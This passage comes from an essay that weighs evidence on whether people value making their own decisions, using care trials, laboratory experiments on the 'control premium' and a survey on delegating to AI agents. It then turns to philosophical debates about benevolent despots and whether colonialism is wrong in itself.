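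The averages don't show the large differences between groups. People with mental health problems reported a better quality of life with a budget, and younger physically disabled people were more satisfied with their support. Older people with a budget reported lower psychological well-being than older people who stayed with conventional services. Many of them did not want the extra work of planning and managing their own care, often because they had asked for help when they were ill or in a crisis. Their budgets were also smaller and mostly paid for washing, dressing and meals, which left them fewer choices. Delays were common, and many people in the budget group still had no new support when researchers interviewed them.

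The older people's results are a problem for any theory on which everyone benefits from making their own decisions, but less of a problem for the view that people should be able to choose whether to decide. A budget that someone can hand to a manager and later take back would suit both a young man who wants to hire his own assistants and a widow who wants someone to bring lunch.

### Trials of help with deciding

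The evidence on supported decision-making is much weaker, because most projects have been small and had no comparison group. A Massachusetts pilot that began in 2014 helped nine people with intellectual disabilities choose supporters and write agreements listing the decisions they wanted help with. Evaluators from the Human Services Research Institute found that participants made their own decisions, that supporters respected those decisions, and that some participants became more confident. They found no sign of abuse. A judge ended one man's guardianship. But all nine people had supportive families and services, so the results don't show how the approach would work for people whose only relatives want their money.

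A larger French trial tested something similar for people with severe mental illness. Aurélie Tinland and colleagues (2022) recruited 394 adults with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or schizoaffective disorder who had been in hospital against their will within the past year. Half, chosen at random, were invited to write down what treatment they would want in a crisis, with help from a peer worker who had also been mentally ill. Over the next year, 27 percent of this half had another compulsory admission, compared with 40 percent of the others. They also had somewhat fewer symptoms and felt more empowered, though their quality of life did not clearly improve.

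This is good evidence that helping people decide can reduce coercion without making them sicker, even when illness sometimes impairs their judgement. Why it worked is less clear. The document may have given patients more control over their treatment, but talking to someone who had recovered from a similar illness could have helped on its own. The trial also did not test what happens when a patient in a crisis rejects what she wrote while well.

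### Separating control from what it brings

In each of these trials, people who got control also got something else, such as more hours of care, a familiar helper or a sympathetic listener. Better results therefore don't show whether they valued control for its own sake or only for what it got them. This matters for the argument about AI because a good enough AI could supply the hours of care, the familiar helper and perhaps the sympathetic listener.

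One way around the problem is to give two groups the same services and let only one of them choose. The psychologist Richard Schulz (1976) did this with 40 residents of a retirement home. University students visited three groups of residents for about two months. Residents in the first group decided when the students came and how long they stayed. Each resident in the second group got the same visits as someone in the first and knew when to expect them, but had no say in the schedule. Visitors to the third group came unannounced, and a fourth group had no visits.

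The first two groups did equally well in health and well-being, and better than the other two. Knowing when a visitor would come seems to have mattered more than deciding it. When Schulz and Barbara Hanusa followed up with the residents later, both of those groups had declined since the visits stopped. With only ten people in each group, Schulz could easily have missed a modest benefit from control. The timing of a student's visit also matters much less than who washes you or where you live.

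A trial of home care could use the same idea with higher stakes. Each participant would first write a care plan with an adviser, including whom they wanted to hire. Researchers would then randomly give authority over the plan either to the disabled person or to a manager, who could overrule the person but would have privately agreed to follow the plan unless it became dangerous. The two groups would get nearly the same care, so a lasting difference in how they felt would have to come from who had authority. The trial would not separate the standing explanation from the authorship explanation, because people assigned a manager would both lack authority over their plan and be subject to the manager's power.

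A third group would have a manager who relied on the manager's own judgement and whose previous clients had done better than people who managed for themselves. After a year, everyone would switch to a different arrangement, so that they could compare self-management with good management from experience. They would then choose which to keep, and researchers would vary how many hours of care they had to give up to stay in charge. If people gave up hours to take back control from a manager they agreed was better, that would be strong evidence for authorship. If most stayed with the manager, that would be evidence against it, but only weak evidence if they could change their minds later, and no ethics committee would let researchers make the choice permanent.

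## Laboratory experiments on paying to decide for oneself

People who gained control in the care trials also gained other things, such as more hours of help. In the laboratory, economists can fix what each decision-maker would deliver and measure how much expected money people give up to stay in charge, which they call the control premium. Someone who pays it when letting someone else decide would be at least as good for her can't be objecting to bad results.

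### The delegation game

The most careful measurement comes from *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2013). The experiment paired a "principal", who started with the right to run a risky project, with an "agent", who might take it over. Whoever ran the project chose between two versions, one usually a little better for the principal and the other for the agent, and then paid for a chance of success. In one of the ten games, an E percent chance cost 0.01E² points. If the principal's version succeeded, she got 220 points and the agent got 190. If the agent's version succeeded, these amounts were reversed. If the project failed, each got 100.

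The principal named the lowest chance of success that the agent would have to pay for before she would let him run the project. The agent had already chosen in private what chance to pay for, and he got the project if that chance met her minimum. Whatever she expects him to do, she gains nothing by naming a minimum other than the one she really wants, so her answer marks the point at which she is indifferent between keeping the decision and giving it up.

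Her choices define two lotteries. The control lottery is what she faces if she runs the project, and the delegation lottery is what she faces if the agent only just meets her minimum and picks the version he likes. Because she is indifferent between the two situations,

value of the control lottery + intrinsic value of deciding = value of the delegation lottery.

Suppose a principal would pay 36 points for a 60 percent chance of success. Her control lottery gives her 184 points with a probability of 60 percent and 64 points otherwise, which averages 136. If she delegates, the agent bears the cost, and she gets 190 points for success and 100 for failure. If she cared only about her average winnings, she would demand a 40 percent chance of success from the agent, because that also averages 136. If she demands 60 percent instead, the delegation lottery averages 154, so she is turning down offers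 worth up to 154 points to keep a project worth 136. Deciding for herself is therefore worth 18 points to her, or about 13 percent of the control lottery's average value.

Comparing averages can mislead, though, because a principal may dislike risk or care about what the agent earns. In the second part of the experiment, Bartling and colleagues therefore asked principals for the smallest certain sum they would accept instead of each lottery. They presented the 20 lotteries from the ten games in random order, with the same payments to a second person but no mention of projects or agents, and did not tell principals that the lotteries came from their own earlier choices. A principal's caution or generosity affects these sums just as it affected her minimum. If she values the delegation lottery more highly, the difference is what she was paying to decide for herself.

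On average, principals priced the delegation lotteries 16.7 percent higher than the control lotteries. Of the 69 principals, 83 percent paid a premium on average, and 16 percent did the opposite. Average winnings differed by only 7.1 percent, so the size of the premium depends a good deal on the measure. When the researchers doubled all the payoffs, the premium roughly doubled, which suggests that people were not just paying a small fixed sum for the pleasure of choosing.

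The premium was also larger when the agent's interests were closer to the principal's. In two of the games, both versions of the project paid everyone the same, so the agent had no reason to choose against the principal's interests. Principals still paid to keep control, although in one of these games the difference in average winnings was not statistically significant. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people feel more comfortable making decisions that also benefit someone else. The finding is a problem for the view that people want control only as a defence against rulers with different aims.

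But the average principal would give up the decision for a premium of 17 percent, and most would have handed it to an agent who could do a third better than they could. In the surveys about imaginary societies, by contrast, many people wanted far larger gains before they would give up elections.

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, found a similar preference with a simpler task. Participants bet either that they would answer a quiz question correctly or that a partner would answer a different one correctly. The researchers separately asked them how likely each correct answer was. Given these estimates, participants would have bet on themselves 56.4 percent of the time if they had only wanted money, but they actually did so 64.9 percent of the time. The average participant gave up between 8 and 15 percent of the expected earnings from the bets.

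Using participants' own estimates matters because people overrate themselves. A 2012 version of *The Control Premium* reports that participants were 20 percent more likely to bet on themselves than people who wanted only money and judged everyone's chances accurately would be. Overconfidence explained some of this excess, but only a preference for control could account for 34 percent of it. Better information would remove the overconfidence, so counting how often people refuse to delegate would overestimate how much they would value control on reflection.

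### Choice, power and interference

A principal who keeps a decision makes her own choice, avoids having someone else choose for her, and gains power over another person. *Decision Rights* (Neri and Rommeswinkel, 2018) separates these motives by distinguishing freedom, interference and power. A player has freedom if her preferences affect her own outcome, suffers interference if someone else's preferences affect her outcome, and has power if her preferences affect someone else's outcome. Neri and Rommeswinkel measure influence in bits, the unit of information theory. If preferring a card raises a player's chance of getting it from one half to one, she has log₂(1 ÷ ½) = 1 bit of influence.

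In one experiment, a player bid for the right to pick one of two cards, and if the bid failed, a second player picked instead. One card paid the bidder more than the other, but the second player did not know which one, and he chose for his own profit. In a round where the cards paid the bidder 90 and 40 points, winning replaced an even chance of either amount with a certain 90, so it was worth 25 points to someone indifferent to risk. The researchers measured each bidder's attitude to risk separately and estimated that bidders offered about 11 points more than that attitude would justify. Across all rounds, they overbid by about 20 percent of the difference between the two payoffs.

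In some rounds, the bidder's choice of card did not affect the other player's payoff, so winning gave no power, but people still bid about the same. In another version of the game, the winner got a box with only one card in it, which protected her from the other player's choice but gave her nothing to choose. People overbid by about as much as before. Neri and Rommeswinkel conclude that most participants disliked interference and did not much value freedom or power. An aversion to interference best explained the bids of between 56 and 77 percent of people, and ordinary attitudes to money and risk explained most of the rest.

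If this interpretation is right, people are paying not to be at someone else's mercy, which fits the explanation based on standing better than the one based on authorship. But only 22 people bid in the crucial one-card version. In the other versions, winning always brought both freedom and protection from interference, so those bids can't show which one people wanted.

Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, got nearly the opposite result. They repeated the delegation game with students in France and Japan, and changed who the agent was. Some principals faced a person and others faced a bot, a simple program that chose its chance of success at random. A third group faced a bot that decided on behalf of a person who had no say. Against a bot alone, a principal has nobody to dominate and nobody to resent, so any premium must come from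 what the researchers call self-reliance, the desire to carry out one's own decision. The other two motives come from subtraction:

- Power is the premium against a bot with a passive person, minus the premium against a bot alone.
- Independence from others is the premium against a person, minus the premium against a bot with a passive person.

Self-reliance was worth 36.5 points in France and 40.9 in Japan. Power was worth about 6 points in France and minus 9 in Japan, and independence about minus 1 and minus 12. None of these last four figures differed significantly from zero at the 5 percent level. Across both countries, 89 percent of the principals paid a premium on average. These results fit the authorship explanation well and are evidence against the standing explanation, because a random number generator cannot have higher standing than a person.

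Ferreira and colleagues plausibly suggest that the two experiments may differ because of timing. Their principals had made plans for the project and may have wanted to see them carried out, whereas Neri and Rommeswinkel's bidders did not yet know which card they would want. Measuring self-reliance as whatever premium remains against a bot also has a weakness, because anything else that inflates the premium, such as confusion about a complicated game, will be counted as self-reliance. The researchers controlled for several such causes, including cognitive ability and loss aversion, but they concede that the experiment is abstract and demands a lot of its participants.

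### Refusing the same answer from someone else

In both of these experiments, the other decision-maker was selfish or random. In *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship*, Lübbecke and Schnedler (2020) studied people who were offered help. Participants tried to solve a logical puzzle for a bonus, and another participant, the paternalist, could step in with the correct solution. A participant who had already solved the puzzle could accept the intervention or pay to insist on her own solution, which was identical, so paying could not change the result.

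About a fifth of those who had solved the puzzle insisted on their own solution, and they were willing to pay €2.10 on average, or about 26 percent of the bonus, to do so. Lübbecke and Schnedler then varied what the paternalist would learn. About a quarter of people resisted when the paternalist would learn only that they had resisted, and about as many did when the paternalist would also learn that they had solved the puzzle, so they were evidently not paying to prove their competence. When the paternalist would learn only whether they had solved the puzzle, about 14 percent resisted, which was still higher than the rate of equally costly mistakes.

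So some people wanted to be the author of the solution even if nobody would know, and others wanted the paternalist to know that they had refused. The first group is the clearest evidence for authorship in any of these experiments, because a better or kinder paternalist could have offered them nothing more. But the group is small, as roughly four in five people who had solved the puzzle took the help, and some of those who refused may have made a mistake. They had also already solved the puzzle, and people may be more attached to an answer they have found than to a decision they have yet to make.

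### Decisions by groups

Experiments with individuals are only indirect evidence about collective authorship. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020) gave the principal's role in the delegation game to teams of two. Teammates could chat for as long as they liked but had to agree on every choice. The researchers expected teams to pay a smaller premium than individuals, because teams usually behave more like the money-maximizers of economic theory.

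On average, individuals paid a premium of 17.0 percent, almost exactly the original Zurich figure, and teams paid 17.6 percent. The researchers then divided the 30 teams by their answers to a questionnaire given at the end. The 21 "smooth" teams, in which neither member reported feeling excluded or giving up, paid 8.6 percent. In four of the ten games, their premium was not clearly different from zero. The other nine teams paid 38.7 percent.

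Perhaps people who share a decision comfortably are more willing to give it away than people who have fought over it. Or talking things through may have helped the teams that got on well notice that they were giving up money. The figures may also mean less than either interpretation suggests, because the researchers randomly assigned people to decide alone or in teams, but not how well the teams got on. Muddled teams may have given inconsistent answers in the two parts of the experiment, which would both make them unhappy and distort their premium. With only nine such teams, a few unusual ones could also shift the average a lot.

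Pairs who must agree are a poor model of a country, since each member has a veto. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, studied majority voting in groups of four students at Brown University. In each round, two members of a group chose whether to cooperate. They earned 50 points each if both did and 40 each if neither did. If only one cooperated, the cooperator got 10 and the other got 60. Each person therefore earned more by not cooperating, whatever the other did, though both earned more if both cooperated than if neither did.

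After ten rounds the groups voted on a fine that would cut the 60 points to 48. The computer then chose at random whether to count a group's votes. If it ignored them, it also chose at random whether to impose the fine. It told everyone whether the votes had counted. Groups that choose a fine may contain more cooperative people, so the researchers compared people who had voted the same way. The table gives the share who cooperated in the next round.

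| | Fine, chosen by vote | Fine, imposed by computer | No fine, chosen by vote | No fine, imposed by computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voted for the fine | 82% | 58% | 24% | 24% |
| Voted against the fine | 41% | 42% | 15% | 4% |
| Everyone | 72% | 50% | 18% | 15% |

Among people who had voted for the fine, far more cooperated when the group had chosen it than when the computer had imposed it. A ruler who imposed exactly the laws that people would have chosen might therefore get worse results than if people had chosen those laws themselves. Self-government would have this practical advantage even if nobody valued it for its own sake.

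The experiment also gives some support to the case for good rule from outside. Nearly half of the participants voted against the fine, although it made cooperation easier to sustain, and cooperation was much higher under an imposed fine than with no fine. Among people who had voted against the fine, cooperation was at first no higher when the group chose the fine than when it was imposed, which suggests that they did not feel the group's decision was their own. In some later rounds they did cooperate more under a chosen fine, but partly because they were meeting more partners who cooperated.

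Authorship probably does not explain even the behaviour of the people who had voted for the fine. Under the fine, cooperating pays only if one's partner is at least 94 percent likely to cooperate, so people have to trust each other, and a vote may help them build that trust. Dal Bó and colleagues argue that the effect did not come from what the result told people about how others had voted. But *The Democracy Effect*, which later confirmed the 2010 result with a new method, found no such effect when people did real work for pay that did not depend on anyone else's effort. If people worked harder simply because they had chosen the rules, the effect should have appeared there too, so it is more likely that voting helps people cooperate.

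None of the students had to give up money for the right to vote, so the experiment doesn't measure a collective control premium. To measure one, researchers would have to let a group choose between making its own rules and earning more under rules made by an outsider. They would also need to separate each member's wish to have a vote from her wish for the group to govern itself.

### Handing decisions to machines

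The bot in the French and Japanese experiment chose at random, so people's reluctance to delegate to it is weak evidence of how they would treat a capable AI. Lübbecke and Schnedler cite a 2016 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in which people avoided algorithms that predicted much better than they did, but accepted them if they could adjust the predictions slightly.

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, a survey about present-day AI agents. They asked 289 American adults who had used AI about tasks from nine areas of life. People were more willing to delegate travel and communication than decisions about physical or mental health. They were also more willing to delegate if they trusted the agent or expected to save money, and less willing if they feared that automation would make the activity less fulfilling. In written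 answers, many were happy for AI to do most of a task if they could supervise it or have the final say, much like patients who want a doctor to decide with their permission.

Participants answered questions about imaginary situations, and nobody had to pay to keep control. The link with trust could mean that people would delegate more to a better AI, or that people who like AI tend both to trust it and to delegate to it. Researchers could help distinguish these explanations by replacing the agent in the delegation game with an AI that participants had already seen outperform them.

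### Whether the premium would survive reflection

The laboratory decisions were trivial compared with choosing a government. Participants earned about $80 on average in Zurich, €25 in the German experiment and $25 at Brown, and they returned to their ordinary lives a couple of hours later, whatever they had given up. Doubling a small stake is also a very limited test of what people would do with a large one. Most participants were students, who may care more about independence than other groups, such as the older people in the English care trial.

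A larger problem for the argument about AI is that a premium could be either a considered preference or a mistake. Lübbecke and Schnedler describe an experiment by Sloof and von Siemens in which people paid to choose between two identical lotteries, apparently because they believed choosing would improve their luck. Nobody would keep paying for that reason after full reflection. The smooth teams in Buffat and colleagues' experiment are weak evidence that discussion reduces the premium.

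Bartling and colleagues did more than most to rule out mistakes as the reason people paid for control. They trained principals to find their point of indifference, then showed them both lotteries side by side and let them change their minds. In a separate test for belief in lucky choices, 91 percent of principals would pay nothing to roll the dice themselves, and those who would pay did not have higher control premiums. People who paid more in one game also tended to pay more in others, which suggests a fairly stable preference, though a bias can be stable too. Participants received no results until the end, so they couldn't learn from experience what keeping control cost them.

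A better test would add a step after the delegation game. Researchers could show each principal the prices she had put on the two lotteries, explain that she had turned down the one she valued more, and offer her the choice again. Before doing this, they could let her see the results of many rounds and hear the best arguments for keeping the decision and for giving it up. If she then delegated, the premium she had paid to keep control was probably a mistake. If she understood exactly what she was losing and still kept the decision, that would be much better evidence that she valued deciding for herself.

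## Thought experiments about rulers who govern well

Laboratory researchers can control what a decision-maker will deliver, but only when little is at stake. Philosophers can imagine someone who has power over a whole country and never abuses it, and ask whether anything objectionable remains. They can also stipulate that the ruler is kind, that the ruled are competent or that everyone has equal rights, which is rarely possible with historical cases. But the result is only a judgement about an imaginary case, and the great deal that people know about real rulers may influence it.

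### Mill's good despot

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill attacked the common saying that despotism would be the best form of government if a good despot could be guaranteed. He granted, for the sake of argument, that the laws would be good, the taxes light and the officials honest. But he pointed out that this would require the despot to be "an all-seeing one", with detailed knowledge of every branch of administration in every district, or at least able to pick people who could do the work for him.

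Mill objected to what a good despot would do to his subjects. He expected most of them to lose interest in everything beyond their private lives, because few people think hard about questions they will never help to decide. He thought their sympathies would shrink too, because people who have nothing to do for their country stop caring about it. He considered a good despot worse than a bad one in a civilised country, since comfort would weaken the will to resist. He wrote that the mild rule of Augustus had prepared the Romans for Tiberius.

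Mill's argument is about results, which he understood broadly. In his view, a despot who left people passive and narrow would not have governed them well, so the argument is closest to the bad-rule explanation. It would no longer hold if a ruler could keep people's minds active in some other way.

Mill also thought that any real education eventually makes people "claim to have the control of their own actions". His example was the French philosophers of the eighteenth century, who were taught by Jesuits. If he was right, people who think more will want more control over their own lives, and the argument about AI depends on this. But those philosophers lived under a bad government, and some of them, including Voltaire, put their hopes in enlightened monarchs. They also grew up under an absolute monarchy and wrote a great deal about politics, which is some evidence against Mill's claim that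 despotism makes people passive.

His second objection is about standing and does not depend on passivity. Suppose the despot allows a free press and elected councils. Sooner or later most people will oppose something the despot wants. If he gives way, he has become a constitutional king, and if he doesn't, he has to suppress them. However much liberty he left them in the meantime, they would know that they held it "on sufferance", as the slaves of "a prudent, or indulgent, master".

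Mill did not think everyone was entitled to make these objections. He worked for the East India Company for 35 years, and in *On Liberty* he excluded children and societies he considered backward from his principle of liberty. Chiu and Taylor's *The Self-Extinguishing Despot* sets out the conditions he placed on despotism over such societies. The despot had to aim to improve the people, succeed, and give up power once they could learn through "free and equal discussion". He would first teach them obedience and steady work, for which Mill thought even slavery might be justified. Fixed laws would then replace personal orders, so that people began to manage their own affairs. Finally, they would learn to resist tyrants. Mill opposed treating the Mormons this way, even though he thought their polygamy violated the principle of liberty, because missionaries could try to persuade them to give up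 the practice.

Mill therefore held the competence explanation as a moral view, that people are entitled to govern themselves once they are able to. The weakness of his position is that the ruler decides when they are able. Naoroji was already criticising British rule in 1867, six years after Mill's book appeared, and the British stayed for another eighty years. Chiu and Taylor also find that Mill never properly explained why a despot would work towards his own removal.

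### The kind master

Mill's indulgent master resembles the gentle master in the theory of domination that Philip Pettit set out in *Republicanism* (1997). The gentle master's slave does what he likes, but only because the master lets him, so he has to watch the master's moods and keep his favor.

On this view, interference is not always domination. If a man gives a friend the key to his drinks cupboard and tells him not to hand it back before morning, the friend does not dominate him by refusing to return it at midnight. A government can likewise restrict its citizens without dominating them if they control how it does so.

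This is the standing explanation in its strongest form, because the objection holds however good the master's character is. Robert Sparrow has applied it to AI for that reason. Under this explanation, unlike the authorship explanation, people can leave most decisions to someone else, as long as they can check and remove whoever makes them.

Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that how free someone is depends on how likely others are to interfere. Real masters are a poor guide here because they lose their tempers, fall into debt and die, and their heirs may be crueller. If a kind master could never change and would never be replaced, the slave would have nothing to fear and could object only to his inferior rank. Some people find that bad enough, but it is a smaller complaint than being at the mercy of someone who might turn on him.

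### Makers and takers

Stilz applies the method to colonies, comparing three accounts of why decolonization was morally required. The instrumentalist account is that colonial governments were unjust. The democratic account is that colonial subjects had no vote. The associative account, which Stilz defends, is that colonial subjects could not affirm the institutions imposed on them. These accounts correspond roughly to bad rule, standing and authorship respectively, and none corresponds to the competence explanation.

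Stilz's example of an instrumentalist is the philosopher Allen Buchanan, who thinks a state may rule if it does a credible job of protecting basic human rights by means that respect them. A reformed colonial government could pass that test. Stilz thinks its subjects would still have a complaint, because people are "takers" who benefit from their institutions but also "makers" who want to shape them. She acknowledges that an instrumentalist could deny this, but answers that most people will agree with her.

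Stilz thinks the democratic account recognizes the makers' interest but defines it too narrowly. On the version she considers, people need the vote because excluding them marks them as inferior. To test this, she imagines a different outcome to the Libyan uprising of 2011, in which France overthrows Muammar Qaddafi, annexes the country, governs it justly and gives Libyans exactly the same rights as French citizens. Stilz believes that Libyans would still have a claim to their own state, even though no one is mistreated or marked as inferior.

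She considers and rejects two ways to explain this without giving up the democratic account. The first is that the annexation was undemocratic, but France could have held a referendum across both countries beforehand, and French voters could have passed it on their own. The second is that each Libyan's vote now counts for less, among 72 million other people instead of 6 million, but one vote almost never decides an election in either case, and Germans and Americans put up with the same odds. She concludes that the problem is Libya's lack of a separate say, and that a theory of equal individual votes can't explain why Libya should have one.

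Stilz's own explanation is that citizens sustain a state together by obeying its laws, paying taxes and voting, and can come to value it as their joint creation. In her view, a state has a claim to rule them if it protects their basic rights and most of them actually affirm it. Not everyone values their state this way. Albert Einstein reportedly compared his relationship with his government to one with a life insurance company, and someone like that would lose nothing if an equally just foreign government took over. Stilz accepts that if most people were like Einstein, objections to a reformed empire would be much weaker. She expects most would protest, but calls this an empirical question. The referendums suggest that the answer varies. Norwegians voted almost unanimously to leave a mild union, while the Faroese split almost evenly.

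Affirming institutions is also less demanding than making them. Stilz allows that people can authentically affirm an undemocratic state, provided they are free to speak and organise against it. On her view, a good ruler whom people freely came to endorse could therefore be legitimate, even if the people made few of the decisions themselves. She also puts basic rights before affirmation. If a people could not yet sustain decent institutions, foreigners could govern them provisionally, but an impartial international body should judge whether they were ready to govern themselves. Stilz thus accepts part of the competence explanation, but adds the independent check that Mill left out.

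### Ireland, Algeria and Hawaii

Ireland and Algeria are the real cases closest to the imaginary Libya, because people in both had the vote and still wanted independence. Stilz traces their alienation to conquest and to rulers who set themselves apart as a superior class. She compares such peoples to a woman whose husband used to be an alcoholic. He may be sober and loving now, but she can reasonably want to end the marriage because of what he was like before.

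The comparison is persuasive, but the reason for leaving in it is past mistreatment, so it supports the bad-rule and standing explanations at least as much as the authorship explanation. In Algeria the mistreatment was still going on, since French forces were torturing prisoners in the same decade that Algerians got full voting rights. Scotland and Quebec fit her theory better because neither has a comparable history of oppression, and she gives their claims less weight.

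Stilz uses Hawaii as her example of a conquered people who came to accept their new state. American plantation owners overthrew the Hawaiian queen in 1893, and the United States annexed the islands five years later. In a referendum in June 1959, about 94 percent of those who voted supported statehood. Stilz misdates the referendum to 1954 and writes that 93 percent of the population voted for statehood.

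The bigger problem is that independence was not on the ballot. Voters could accept immediate statehood or reject it, which would leave Hawaii a territory whose residents could not vote for president and had no voting member of Congress. Native Hawaiians, including those of mixed descent, were by then less than a fifth of the population. In 1897, when there were only about 40,000 of them, more than 21,000 people signed petitions against annexation.

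The result shows that most residents preferred equal membership to an inferior status, which fits the standing explanation. It doesn't show that the people who lost their country in 1893, or their descendants, came to affirm American rule. Some may have, but we can't tell how many from the vote.

### Fair terms and peaceful takeovers

Ypi, in *What's Wrong with Colonialism*, argues that even benign colonialism is wrong because it creates a political association that denies its members "equal and reciprocal terms of cooperation". Drawing on Immanuel Kant, she applies this standard both to how an association begins and to how it then runs. On her view, peoples who come into contact have a duty to set up fair institutions together, but neither may force even fair institutions on the other. A signed treaty is not always enough to establish consent. In the English text of the Treaty of Waitangi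 (1840), Maori chiefs gave up sovereignty to Queen Victoria, but the Maori text let them keep their chieftainship.

Ypi's objection to force goes beyond equal terms, which sound like the standing explanation. Weltman (2024), in *Saving cosmopolitanism from colonialism*, discusses her answer to someone who would annex a badly ruled people in order to treat them better. Ypi compares this to parents who forced their child into a bad marriage and then force the child into a good one. Weltman points out that the equality of the second marriage makes no difference. The child objects to being forced, which makes this an argument for authorship.

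In *On the Distinctive Procedural Wrong of Colonialism*, Valentini replies to Ypi with an imagined case that has no colonial history. Sweden peacefully takes over Canada, governs it reasonably justly and gives Canadians an equal part in making decisions. If the takeover is wrong because individual Canadians did not consent, then nearly every government is colonial, since hardly anyone has consented to the state they were born into. If it is wrong because Canada did not consent as a group, then a tyrannical government could veto a takeover that its own subjects would welcome.

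Valentini concludes that colonialism was wrong because of what colonizers did, including murder, exploitation and the denial of equal status. These wrongs fall under the bad-rule and standing explanations. She allows that taking over a reasonably just society might wrong its members in another way, perhaps by frustrating their interest as makers, or by showing disrespect, as jumping a queue does in Britain. But she thinks many colonized societies, like their colonizers, were not reasonably just, so not all colonialism could have involved this further wrong.

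*Why Colonialism is Wrong* (Renzo 2019) defends the opposite view. Renzo thinks even a colonizer who committed none of the usual crimes would wrong the people it ruled. He also thinks a wrong to a group can consist entirely of wrongs to its members. In his example, he and his wife have an interest in deciding together how to raise their children. If an outsider overruled them, Renzo would have a complaint even if the outsider imposed the upbringing he had wanted and his wife had not. A bad result can't explain this complaint, so the example is good support for authorship.

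Renzo also compares a colonized people to someone under hypnosis, who still acts but is not the author of what he does. Annexation is more like a coma, because the group no longer acts at all. Renzo applies the comparison even to mild colonial rule. In 1926 Donald Cameron, the governor of Tanganyika, passed a law that was supposed to let Africans govern themselves locally through traditional leaders. Renzo argues that the law would have wronged them even if it had worked as Cameron hoped, because the British would still have had a large part in their decisions.

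Hypnosis makes the case look stronger than it is. It is frightening because it interferes with someone's mind, whereas colonial subjects knew who was giving them orders and often disagreed. A governor who overrules a local council is more like an employer who overrules her staff. The staff may resent it, but few would compare it to being hypnotized.

| Imagined case | What the ruled have | What they lack | Explanation favoured |
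|---|---|---|---|
| Mill's good despot | Good laws and honest officials | Any part in public affairs | Bad rule, if passivity is a harm |
| Pettit's kind master | Freedom to do as they like | Security against a change of heart | Standing |
| Stilz's annexed Libya | Just government and equal votes | A separate state | Authorship |
| Ypi's forced good marriage | Fair treatment | A choice about whether to join | Authorship |
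| Valentini's Swedish Canada | Just government and equal votes | A say in the takeover | None clearly |
| Renzo's benign colonizer | Decent treatment | Control of their own institutions | Authorship |

In the Libyan and Canadian cases, the people taken over can still vote. A reader who sees nothing wrong with Swedish Canada has therefore accepted only that people can share authorship with foreigners. Many of the African leaders Lawrence and Cooper studied were willing to do that. It doesn't follow that people could accept a good ruler they couldn't vote out.

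### What the imagined cases leave out

In *The irrelevance of benevolence*, Chan and Bagg argue that philosophers should stop inventing good despots because these examples distort the subject. Philosophers use them to show that self-rule has value in itself, because otherwise the case against dictators and colonizers would depend on how those rulers happen to behave. Chan and Bagg reply that the historical link between such rule and abuse is strong enough to support the case. They think that appealing to the value of self-rule is weaker, because concern about poverty and violence is far more widely shared across cultures than a commitment to individual autonomy.

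Chan and Bagg also think the method is unfair to anticolonial and democratic movements. Some of these movements did want self-rule for its own sake, but many also acted, perhaps primarily, because of poverty, inequality, repression and dispossession. A theory that sets those things aside implies that the people who fought over them misunderstood their own cause. They add that some claims should not be granted even for the sake of argument. Nobody defending racial equality should begin by supposing that scientific racism is true, and Chan and Bagg see imagining colonialism without its violence as a similar concession.

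Much of this is right as history. Naoroji and the Chartists argued largely from material harm, and the case in the Indian pledge also rested largely on it. The national differences that Adserà and colleagues found in support for elections also fit the point about culture. But knowing what drove the movements doesn't settle what would be wrong with a good ruler. Advocates of a handoff propose a ruler without the usual faults, and people have to imagine such a ruler to judge the proposal. The long record of abuse is a good reason to doubt that the ruler would be as described, but that is a different objection from saying that the arrangement would be bad even if the description were true.

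In *The Fundamental Wrong of Colonialism* (2025), Ritwik Agrawal and Allen Buchanan, whom Stilz uses as her example of an instrumentalist, make a related complaint about Stilz, Ypi and Renzo. They argue that the fundamental wrong was the colonizers' assumption that colonized people could not manage their own affairs, which in effect gave them the status of children. This assumption helped make severe economic injustice and humiliation possible, and Agrawal and Buchanan think that theories centred on self-determination neglect both. They agree that denying self-government was a serious wrong, but consider the denial of personal autonomy more basic.

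This account combines the competence explanation with the standing explanation. It also explains why many grievances remained after formal independence, which the authorship explanation handles badly. Agrawal and Buchanan hold that the most serious wrongs outlasted colonial rule because the inequalities of power did.

Weltman (2026), in *What Is (Fundamentally or Per Se) Wrong with Colonialism*, replies that they have changed the subject, because Stilz, Ypi and Renzo were asking whether colonialism would be wrong without the atrocities, not which actual wrong lay behind the others. He also doubts that colonizers always made the assumption. James I, in the charter he granted to colonists in Virginia, expected them to trade with Native Americans using coins. France justified invading Algeria partly on the grounds that the ruler of Algiers had struck the French consul, which would hardly have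 been an insult if the French had regarded him as a child. Japan colonized Korea for strategic reasons, and its officials treated Koreans as potential Japanese citizens.

Weltman is right about the change of subject, and his examples show that conquest did not always begin with a theory of incapacity. They are weaker evidence of what colonized people resented, because rulers who begin by wanting gold or security can still come to treat their subjects as children. The Virginia charter itself calls Native Americans "Infidels and Savages".

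### Whether colonialism is wrong in itself

Some philosophers accept that a good enough colonial government would be permissible. Weltman is a cosmopolitan: he thinks that moral duties do not stop at borders. In his 2024 article, he argues that colonialism is wrong because of its effects, which were so terrible that nobody needs a further reason to condemn it. He counts Valentini and the political theorist Charles Beitz as allies. He also cites the Indian pledge of 1930, whose argument was indeed mostly about harm.

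Weltman imagines Afghans starving in a famine who seize part of Colorado to grow food and set up a democratic government that respects everyone's rights. In another case, citizens of a former British colony lose their land to climate change and peacefully occupy the Isle of Wight after Britain refuses to let them immigrate. He thinks the Coloradans and the British might not have the kind of complaint that real colonial subjects had.

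These examples mix good government with desperate need. A lost hiker may break into a cabin to avoid freezing, but the owner still has some grounds to complain about the damage. Weltman gives a cleaner example, in which Canada bloodlessly annexes the United States and brings universal health care and better gun laws, and he sees no objection to this in principle. Many Americans would probably disagree, including some who want universal health care.

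Weltman's stronger argument is that a right to self-determination strong enough to rule out every benign takeover would also tend to let a rich region secede to avoid paying taxes for poorer ones. It would let Quebec leave Canada against the wishes of the First Nations who live there and fear they would be worse off. Weltman also notes that Stilz permits temporary foreign rule in some circumstances, so even she does not treat colonialism as always wrong. This is a good argument against giving authorship absolute priority, but authorship could still matter even if other considerations sometimes outweigh it.

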